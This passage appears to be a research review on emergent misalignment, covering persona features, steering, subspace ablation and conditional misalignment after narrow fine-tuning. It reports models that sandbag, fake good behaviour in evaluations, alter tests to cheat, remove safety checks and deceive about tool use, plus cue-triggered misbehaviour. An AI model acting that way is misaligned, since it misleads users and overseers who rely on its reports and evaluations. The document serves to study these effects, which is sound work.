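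The most influential feature, called the toxic persona, was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responded to jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Adding it to GPT-4o made the model talk like a comic-book villain, while subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The increase in its activation distinguished all the misaligned models, including those trained on insecure code, from the aligned ones. So the GPT-4o models trained on advice and those trained on code shared at least one feature, although the code models differed most from the others in the rest of their features.

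The toxic persona feature can also give early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was already clearly more active, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment became visible at about 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

Most of the other influential features concerned sarcasm, satire or fiction. One was active on sarcastic bad advice and another on descriptions of "what not to do". The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while a satire feature did lead to factual errors. So a model that falsely says bleach cures a cold may be doing something closer to parody than deceit.

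In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated this kind of search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of its answers misaligned, and compared it with a copy trained on good advice. Features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, while those related to refusals, empathy and being an assistant fell. The paper's summary also lists deception among the features that rose, but the results have no separate category for it. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment.

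They selected 126 features whose descriptions seemed relevant, and 25 of them caused misalignment when added to a model trained on good advice. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. For three of the models, they also tested features chosen at random from the same lists of most-changed features. On average, these made at most 0.2% of answers misaligned, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. Subtracting a feature from a misaligned model could lower its misalignment rate to about 1%.

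How much a feature rose did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour. A monitor that tracked only the largest changes could miss features with a strong effect. Similarly, some probes detect lies but don't control them. Some of the most effective interventions used features unrelated to villains. For example, strengthening a Llama feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misalignment after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%.

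### Holding the direction out of training

Finding a feature after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the training depended on it. In July 2026, Nadaf tested for this dependence using a persona subspace, a small set of directions he extracted before any misalignment training.

He had the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model process the same reply under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the reply was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description. He did this in four subject areas and kept the four main directions of difference in each. On a scale where 1 means identical subspaces, the four areas overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Some overlap is expected because every area used the same contrast between reckless and cautious. But the part common to the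 four areas overlapped by only 0.18 with the equivalent subspace for writing style, so it doesn't just reflect tone.

He then intervened in four ways:

| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% of answers misaligned | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% after removing a random subspace |
| Stop some of the weights from changing along the subspace | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% with no restriction |
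| Remove the subspace only when the fine-tuned model answers | 36% of the misalignment disappears | No reduction with a random subspace |
| Add the subspace to the original model | Up to 45.4% misaligned | No misalignment with a random vector of the same size |

The last result is the most convincing because misalignment rose steadily with the strength of the intervention, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. Intervening on a direction that already exists in an ordinary assistant is therefore enough to make it behave badly on many subjects.

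The fall to zero is harder to interpret because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was trained on. A measure of that learning fell from 0.90 to 0. If a model never learns to give bad medical advice, it isn't surprising that it doesn't behave badly elsewhere. Nadaf points out that the measure is partly circular, since it uses the same alignment scores as the main test. For the same reason, he doesn't count the success of a benign fine-tune under the same restriction as independent evidence. The intervention might also remove the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

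Removing random directions is also a weak comparison for this test. A few random directions usually contain very little of what the model is computing, so we would expect removing them to do nothing. A better comparison would remove directions along which the activations vary as much as they do in the persona subspace.

The second row of the table shows that blocking the weights does not block the activations, because training can change other weights so that later activations still move along the forbidden directions. Attempts to edit the subspace out of the weights afterwards also failed. In one edited model, about 97% of the removed direction had re-formed, and the same strength of steering was enough to make the model misaligned again.

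Steering a model away from a persona direction during training can even make it more misaligned. In an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that Nadaf describes, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to the training compensating for the steering. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a persona vector, the model represented the trait along other directions instead.

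### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

A model trained only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine and nothing else. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that this narrow solution is harder to learn than a general one that extends beyond medicine. They compared the two by efficiency, roughly how well a solution fits the training examples for a given change to the weights, and by stability, roughly how well it holds up when the weights are changed slightly.

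A small example shows why the narrow solution can cost more. Suppose each prompt has two inputs, one that is always 1 and one, *m*, that is 1 for medical prompts and 0 for others. The model's recklessness is

*r* = *w*₁ + *w*₂*m*

and both weights start at 0. Training on medical prompts demands *r* = 1 when *m* = 1. The narrow solution is *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1, which is a change of size 1. But *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0.5 fits the training data just as well with a change of size 0.71, and this is the solution that ordinary gradient descent finds. On every other subject, the model now has a recklessness of 0.5. Nothing in the training data discouraged this, because all the prompts were medical. Adding careful answers on other subjects would require *r* = 0 when *m* = 0, and training would then find the narrow solution.

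The example resembles some real experiments. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by adding an update to a single weight matrix. The update can move the activations along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the prompt. The example also shows that, for the behavior to spread, the model must already have something like *r*, a direction that later layers turn into reckless answers on any subject.

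In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrow solution by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with many different learning schedules. No schedule produced a model that had learned the advice equally well and was much better aligned elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that all their runs may have ended at the same solution, so the result shows that the narrow solution is hard to reach by accident but doesn't rule out that it exists. They also found that fine-tuning moved activations on training prompts and unrelated prompts in similar directions, as the training claim requires.

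As the example predicts, the change in weights also has more effect on prompts that resemble the training data, because they share more of its inputs. Li and colleagues measured how far 822 ordinary user prompts were from the training prompts in the original model's activations. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They report the best layer for each combination and average the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance would probably predict single answers less well.

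They take this as evidence against the persona explanation, because a model with an evil system prompt showed no such decline with distance. I don't think it is strong evidence. They kept only prompts to which another model, told to be evil, gave a clearly evil answer. That removed most of the prompts on which a decline might have appeared. A model could also have one persona direction that fine-tuning activates more strongly on familiar prompts, like the lying direction with separate switches described at the start.

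Repairing a model can also be quick. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code with 35 steps of training on secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. But when Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and repaired models in *An Emergent Mirage*, most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared once they controlled for response length. Nadaf replies that the difference in length was in the safe answers that Rao, Gong and colleagues had generated themselves, so it doesn't undermine the earlier evidence that misalignment spreads.

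### Selecting a character or losing one

The persona selection account explains what the shared direction might represent. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note that language models first learn to predict text by many kinds of people and fictional characters. They argue that later training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant. On their view, training the model to give reply *y* to prompt *x* makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say *y* in response to *x*.

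We can write this as Bayes' rule, though nobody claims that training follows it exactly:

P(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(character) × P(*y* | *x*, character)

Suppose the model starts out 99% confident that the Assistant is helpful and 1% confident that it is malicious. A helpful character writes insecure code unasked 2% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. One example of unrequested insecure code raises the probability of malice to 20%, and a second raises it to 86%. If both characters would supply insecure code 90% of the time when a user asks for it for a course, those examples leave the probability of malice at 1%. This matches the difference that Betley and colleagues found between the two versions of their data.

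The account also covers personas that aren't evil. Marks and colleagues mention a model that said the United States has 38 states after training on archaic bird names, presumably because a nineteenth-century writer would use those names and give that number. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

The account suggests that the effects of training on a lie should spread more or less widely depending on what the lie reveals about the liar. A character who conceals an illegal trade might well also fail a test on purpose. One who praises a friend's bad poem is probably just kind, so training on white lies might make the model gentler without making it conceal illegal trades. Training on instructed lies should have the narrowest effects, because telling one is evidence only of obedience.

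Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, proposes instead that fine-tuning weakens the effects of the model's earlier safety training. His example is a reply in which a character wishes it could kill dangerous humans. A Qwen model fine-tuned on insecure code gave this reply nearly the same probability as the original text-prediction model did, while the ordinary assistant gave it a much lower one. Vetter and colleagues' finding that assistant features fall is also consistent with this explanation.

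However, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test prompts, in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the ordinary model. Loss of safety training can't explain this result, although the model may have lost other parts of its training as an assistant.

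Giordani also compared the weight changes that identical code would cause under the ordinary and educational prompts, and found that the two often pointed in opposite directions. But he had first subtracted an average from the changes. If that average covered both sets, subtracting it would exaggerate any difference in direction. For example, changes of (10, 1) and (10, −1) are almost parallel, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

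Nadaf's measurements suggest that training on insecure code and training on educational code change a model in mostly the same way. The first training step on insecure code moved his model further towards misaligned answers than the same step on educational code, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two steps shared. A step on ordinary chat pointed towards misaligned answers more than either. So the apparent intent behind the code makes a small difference at the start of training, on top of a much larger effect that nobody has explained.

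### Dishonesty or general villainy

None of these directions was built to isolate lying. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent or promotes illegal or unethical acts, so advice to rob a bank counts even though it isn't a lie. Nadaf's subspace separates reckless speakers from cautious ones, but a reckless speaker may believe what they say. Most of the effective features in Vetter and colleagues' study involved seeking power and control. Their manipulation features come closest to deception, and one of them, a "Machiavellian strategist", was the most effective feature in Qwen.

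Some of the training data might count as training in lying. The original model probably knows that much of the bad medical advice is false, and insecure code hides a flaw from the user. But professing a love of out-of-tune recorder solos contradicts no fact and harms nobody, and the direction Li and colleagues extracted after training on such tastes still had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the medical one. The shared part may have more to do with abandoning the usual assistant's manner than with lying or malice. The similarity could also come from the method, which compares misaligned answers with aligned ones in each model. If both models give villainous answers, the directions could match even though the training taught different things.

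The best evidence that a model can become less honest without becoming villainous comes from an additional experiment by Wang and colleagues. They studied two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by altering the tests that checked their code. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they removed safety checks more often than models that hadn't learned to cheat. They also more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have, which the researchers call tool deception.

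In the GPT-4o model that cheated, the researchers found a separate feature for deception, which was most active in conversations where one character lies to another. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o increased tool deception more than adding any other feature they tried except one. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model more likely to remove safety checks and invent facts, but did not increase tool deception.

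The separation is incomplete, because the deception feature also increased the other two behaviours and the toxic persona was somewhat more active in the cheating model than in the comparison model. Tool deception also may not always be lying. A model that states the result of a search it never ran might know that it is making the answer up or might be guessing, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that emergent misalignment also makes models less honest under pressure, but a rise in dishonest behaviour doesn't show which direction caused it.

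Projecting the change onto a lying direction wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose villainy is the direction (1, 0) and lying is (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.6. If fine-tuning moves the model two units along villainy, its score on the lying direction rises by 1.2, although nothing specific to lying has changed. The researcher first has to remove the villainy component from the lying direction, which leaves (0, 1) after rescaling to unit length, and the model hasn't moved along that direction.

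She could build the two directions separately by using characters who have one trait without the other. Comparing villains who openly announce their plans with kind people who are equally frank would give a direction for villainy. Comparing friends who praise a bad poem with friends who gently criticise it would give one for lying without malice. She could then fine-tune the model on concealed trades, measure how far it moved along each direction on prompts about poems or exams, and repeat the training with each direction held out in turn. If holding out villainy stopped the lies from spreading but holding out lying did not, the spread would be due to a change of character rather than a common mechanism for deception.

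## Testing whether training a model to be dishonest in one domain makes it dishonest in others

A toy example illustrates when dishonesty should spread from one context to another. Suppose a model's tendency to lie in a context is the dot product of its weights with a vector for that context. Contexts A and B have vectors *a* and *b*, each of length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.5. A training step that rewards lying in A adds *a* to the weights. This raises the tendency to lie by *a*·*a* = 1 in A and by *a*·*b* = 0.5 in B, although the training data contained nothing from B.

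Now suppose the same step also trains honesty in B, which subtracts *b*. The tendency to lie rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in A and changes by 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 in B. Lying therefore spreads by default between contexts that overlap. Honest examples from B can undo the spread, but they also weaken the lying in A.

Seeing lies spread from one context to another isn't enough to show that the two share a representation of lying, because the overlap between them might not involve deception. For example, two contexts could have a cosine of 0.5 because both are sales conversations.

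### Bad advice and lying under pressure

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen models on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice. They fine-tuned other copies on good answers in the same subjects, then tested all of them on parts of MASK.

One part of the test gives the model a fact and a reason to hide it. For example, a salesperson knows that an investigation found harmful substances in the product. Llama's honesty score on this part was 56.9% after training on correct mathematics and 34.3% after training on wrong mathematics. Training on bad financial or legal advice had a larger effect. The score was 49.3% after training on good financial advice and 15.0% after training on the worst financial advice. For legal advice, the scores were 52.6% and 11.7%, respectively.

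The copies trained on good answers are an important control because any fine-tuning can change MASK scores. When prompts pushed Qwen2.5-7B to invent statistics, its honesty score fell from 50% to between 9% and 15% after training on *good* answers. On requests for disinformation, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 28% to 75% after training on good medical advice, and to 100% after training on the worst medical advice. The model may have scored 100% because it learned to write short replies that contain no disinformation; bad advice is unlikely to have made it perfectly honest. A model that is confused about the facts can also score higher, because MASK doesn't count a statement as a lie when the model has no consistent belief.

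The researchers also used DeceptionBench, which has the model reason in writing before it answers. A response counts as deceptive if the reasoning agrees with the model's belief but the answer contradicts it. The table gives the percentage of deceptive responses from Llama after training on good answers and after training on the most severely wrong ones:

| Kind of deception | Code | Mathematics | Medical advice |
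|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12.5 → 34.9 | 16.3 → 32.6 | 14.0 → 25.6 |
| Strategic deception | 23.7 → 34.9 | 26.7 → 36.4 | 26.7 → 35.6 |
| Sandbagging | 33.3 → 32.3 | 36.4 → 30.3 | 36.4 → 51.5 |
| Evading honest answers | 30.4 → 17.1 | 25.6 → 36.6 | 12.8 → 40.0 |
| Faking good behaviour in evaluations | 31.3 → 30.8 | 6.7 → 0.0 | 25.0 → 6.3 |
| All questions | 24.7 → 26.8 | 24.0 → 31.1 | 22.2 → 34.5 |

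If training moved the model along one direction that caused every kind of deception, we would expect all five kinds to increase. Only sycophancy and strategic deception increased after all three kinds of training. But the benchmark has 180 questions, and the percentages imply that only about 16 test for faking good behaviour and about 33 for sandbagging. A six-point change in either category is one or two answers, so these results can't rule out a common cause.

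Mixing even a little bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data made Llama less honest. Its honesty score on the MASK prompts with a fact to hide was 62.8% with no bad advice, 50.4% with 1%, 43.1% with 2% and 33.9% with 20%. In the toy example, honest data undoes the spread only if it comes from context B or something close to it. Ordinary instruction data contains few situations in which the model has a reason to lie, so it may do little to protect honesty in those situations.

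In another experiment, researchers had Llama act as a therapist for simulated users, then trained it on the replies those users rated most highly. They varied the share of users who were biased, meaning that they wanted approval for harmful choices. On DeceptionBench, 27.9% of the trained model's responses were deceptive when no users were biased, 30.5% when 10% were, and 36.5% when all were. The researchers call the increase at 10% noticeable, but it is only about five more deceptive answers out of 180.

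This last experiment comes closest to testing whether learning to please users makes a model lie for other reasons. When all users were biased, sandbagging rose from 39% to 45% and strategic deception from 29% to 38%. When the researchers used a training method that also discouraged badly rated replies, sandbagging reached 61% while sycophancy barely changed. However, the published baselines for this method and the simpler one are identical in every category, so they may not have been measured separately.

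All these experiments measured only behaviour. They show that narrow training can make a model more dishonest in other domains, but they don't directly show that the model has a shared deception direction.

### Lies or learned errors

A model trained on wrong answers may come to believe them rather than learn to lie. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) studied the internal effects of such training in five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. She fine-tuned one copy of each model on correct answers to TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions and another on plausible wrong answers, then trained probes to distinguish the "honest" activations from the "dishonest" ones.

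In four of the models, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers. They also scored at least 0.993 on questions from school and university subjects they hadn't been trained on. The probe for the smallest model, Pythia-1.4B, scored 0.91 on those questions.

A probe could get these scores by detecting which copy of the model produced the activations. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes could distinguish these copies almost perfectly from the first layer. The directions that separated them had cosines mostly below 0.05 with the honesty directions, and she concludes that the two signals are largely separate. As with other probes, a low cosine is only weak evidence that the signals are separate. A better test would run the same copy on both the correct and the wrong answers, so that there would be no difference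 between models to detect.

When she reworded the TruthfulQA questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. She attributes this to the probes' reliance on the original phrasing. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their near-perfect scores on school subjects, where the questions were entirely different, so something else about the test may have changed. Steering along the direction didn't settle what it represents, because the effects were small and inconsistent, and vectors strong enough to have a measurable effect also made the text less fluent.

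Zolfaghari doesn't claim that the models knew the correct answers, and she calls their behaviour "synthetic dishonesty" to distinguish it from strategic deception. Some may already have believed TruthfulQA's misconceptions. Even the copies trained on correct answers got 43% to 53% of the 60 questions in the steering test wrong, by her automated measure. She measured a direction, but nothing yet shows that it represents deception. She also didn't test whether the models lied in other situations, so they may have learned only a set of errors.

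### Training a model against its own beliefs

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested whether it matters that the model disbelieves what it is learning to say. For each of several harmless subjects (mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports), they had a model write wrong answers to questions and rewrite them to be more wrong, then sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. For example, an answer at the lowest level says the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, and one at the highest says it is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on each level, and on correct answers as a control.

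The more wrong the training answers were, the more often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions designed to reveal misalignment. For models trained on mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% at the lowest level of wrongness to over 60% at the highest. In every training subject, the original model's disbelief in the training answers correlated with later misalignment at above 0.8 on the main set of questions and above 0.7 on a second set.

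After fine-tuning, the model wrote wrong answers to new questions from the same subject. But when it had to choose between the correct answer and five wrong ones, it still gave the correct answer the highest probability. This is the best behavioural evidence in these studies that a fine-tuned model was contradicting correct information it had retained.

The model's disbelief increases as the answers become more wrong, but so does their absurdity. An assistant that puts the Eiffel Tower in the sea sounds like it is joking. The more absurd answers may have taught the model to play a character who jokes or misbehaves, whether or not it represented the answers as lies. The satire features in misaligned GPT-4o models suggest this possibility.

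The second experiment reduces this problem by changing only one fact at a time. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that the model firmly believed, including the result of the Brexit referendum. They generated training answers in two ways:

- **Instructed falsehood:** A system prompt told the model to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, for example by claiming that Remain won, and never to admit that this was false.
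- **Immersive falsehood:** A system prompt described a world in which Remain won, explained what followed, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

They removed the system prompts before fine-tuning, so the model saw only questions and answers. Afterwards, they used a truthfulness probe to measure how much of the original belief had survived:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / *s*

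where *s* is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated text. If the probe scores the true statements at 3 on average and the false ones at 1, and *s* is 2, the surviving belief is 1. A negative value means that the false version now ranks higher.

Among the models trained on instructed falsehoods, surviving belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on the main questions and 0.77 on the second set. The 0.96 figure appears to exclude a fact about Pluto, on which the model was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. Immersive falsehoods caused less misalignment than instructed ones on at least 11 of the 12 facts, and in most cases the model came to represent the false version as true.

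This suggests that training a model to lie has broader effects than training it to be sincerely mistaken. Another possible explanation is that a prompt telling a model to answer questions about Britain and the EU incorrectly produces additional errors, while a coherent story keeps the answers consistent. A simple classifier based on word counts could tell the two kinds of answer apart 89% of the time, but only 60% of the time on facts it hadn't seen. So no obvious difference in wording was common to all the facts, but the two kinds of answer could still have differed in how many errors they contained.

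The two experiments are also less consistent with each other than Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest. In the first, the probe distinguished the trained answers from the truth less well as the answers became more wrong, even though misalignment increased. In the second, misalignment was greatest where the probe still separated true from false. The researchers attribute both results to internal inconsistency, meaning disagreement among the model's answers, its multiple-choice probabilities and the probe. But the disagreement in the first experiment is partly between the probe and the multiple-choice probabilities, while in the second it is between the probe and what the model writes. The explanation is harder to test if either kind of disagreement can support it.

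This study did measure movement along a dishonesty direction. The researchers had each model from the first experiment answer 50 neutral questions, and projected its activations onto persona vectors for eight traits. The activations shifted most along the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, and the shifts were larger when the training data was more wrong. This is close to what the training claim predicts, since the questions were unrelated to the false answers in the training data.

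This result does not show that a shared lying direction caused the misalignment. The researchers did not remove the dishonesty vector to see whether the misalignment would disappear, or separate dishonesty from the other traits that shifted. The models also wrote their own answers to the neutral questions, so changes in the text might explain some of the shift. Running the original model on the same answers would check for this.

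The dishonesty vector may also respond to falsehood in general. When the researchers ran the original model over the training data, both kinds of false answer scored higher on dishonesty than the true answers. The instructed falsehoods scored clearly higher than the immersive ones on only four of the seven facts they tested this way, so the vector couldn't reliably identify the training data that would cause more misalignment.

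Finally, the evaluation questions measure general misalignment rather than dishonesty specifically. A model that recommends crimes after training on false trivia may not lie more often about poems, trades or exams. Running MASK on the same models before and after training would directly test whether they lie more.

### An honesty vector that still works after fine-tuning

Herbster and colleagues measured honesty on the MASK benchmark in a Llama-3.3-70B model that they had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector built from the original model raised the score to 79.4% using the fixed-target method and 74.6% using reflection.

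The ten-point fall is fairly modest. Another test of the unmodified model gave a score of 53.6% instead of 56.3%, so the measurement varies by a few points. There was also no copy trained on good financial advice for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from fine-tuning itself.

Herbster and colleagues conclude that the training did not rotate the honesty direction. The result shows that the later layers still respond to the old vector, which could help a developer correct a model after fine-tuning. But it is weak evidence that the direction stayed exactly the same. If the direction had rotated by 60 degrees, a push along the old vector would still have moved the model half as far along the new direction, and these interventions were very strong.

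The recovery also doesn't show that the financial training made the model dishonest by moving it along this direction. Steering had raised the original model's score to almost the same levels. We would expect this from the fixed-target method whatever the training had done, because it gives every token on the dishonest side the same value along the vector, which erases any earlier shift. To check whether the training caused such a shift, one would need to compare the two models' activations on the same prompts before steering.

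Steering was less successful at removing the broader misalignment. Fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and steering lowered it only to 24.2% with the fixed target and 20.8% with reflection. Honesty on MASK ended up far above its original level, while at least half of the misalignment remained. So the honesty vector doesn't account for everything that the financial training changed.

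### Misbehaviour that appears only near the training data

Developers who train a model on bad examples usually train it on good ones too, often without knowing that the bad ones are there. In the toy example, suppose they add just enough honesty training in B to cancel the spread from A, so that the total change in the weights is *a* − 0.5*b*. The tendency to lie then rises by 0.75 in A but doesn't change in B, so a test in B would not detect the increase in A.

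But a prompt from B with a cue from A could have a vector that points halfway between the two. That vector is (*a* + *b*)/√3, so the tendency to lie on this prompt rises by (0.75 + 0)/√3, or about 0.43. Honest data can therefore make a model look safe on standard questions while leaving it dishonest on prompts that resemble the bad examples.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this pattern in several experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In one, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

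They also trained models on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of the standard questions, and GPT-4.1 to at most 2.1%. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt that required answers to be formatted as Python strings. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

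The toy example is too simple to explain all of these results. In it, more bad data always means more misbehaviour. That was true on average, but on some questions misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained enough copies to show that chance doesn't explain this pattern.

Training on good chat examples *after* the insecure code worked much better. With 10,000 examples, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was close to zero on standard questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt, which is a small risk but still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

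The same effect complicates the earlier finding that training on insecure code is nearly harmless when the user requests the code for a security course. GPT-4.1 models trained on that data behaved well on standard questions, but when the researchers presented the questions as a request for class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. In GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on confident, obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt telling the model to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. Developers use prompts like this, called inoculation prompts, to give the model an innocent reason for the bad behaviour. If training on instructed lies teaches only obedience, as the persona selection account suggests, it should have little effect on the model's honesty in other domains.

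Without a system prompt, these models showed no broad misalignment. The misalignment reappeared when the researchers restored the training prompt or used certain harmless prompts, including some that meant the opposite of the training prompt. It was less common, but still occurred, when the model had written its own training answers or when the data included reasoning. Training a model to lie therefore seems to affect its other behavior less when a prompt tells it to lie, but the prompt doesn't fully prevent the effect.

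Dubiński and colleagues measured only behaviour, so a shared direction is again an inference. Their results would fit either a model with one persona direction that different cues switch on or one that learned a separate bad character for each context. Comparing activations on the same question with and without the cue could help distinguish these two explanations. If the cue moved the activations along a direction that also produces lies in other contexts, and removing that direction stopped the misbehaviour, a shared direction would be the better explanation.

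Any test of whether lying spreads should include cues from the dishonest training data. A model trained to conceal trades but chat honestly might judge a poem honestly in an ordinary conversation, but flatter the poet when the request is formatted like a trading report.
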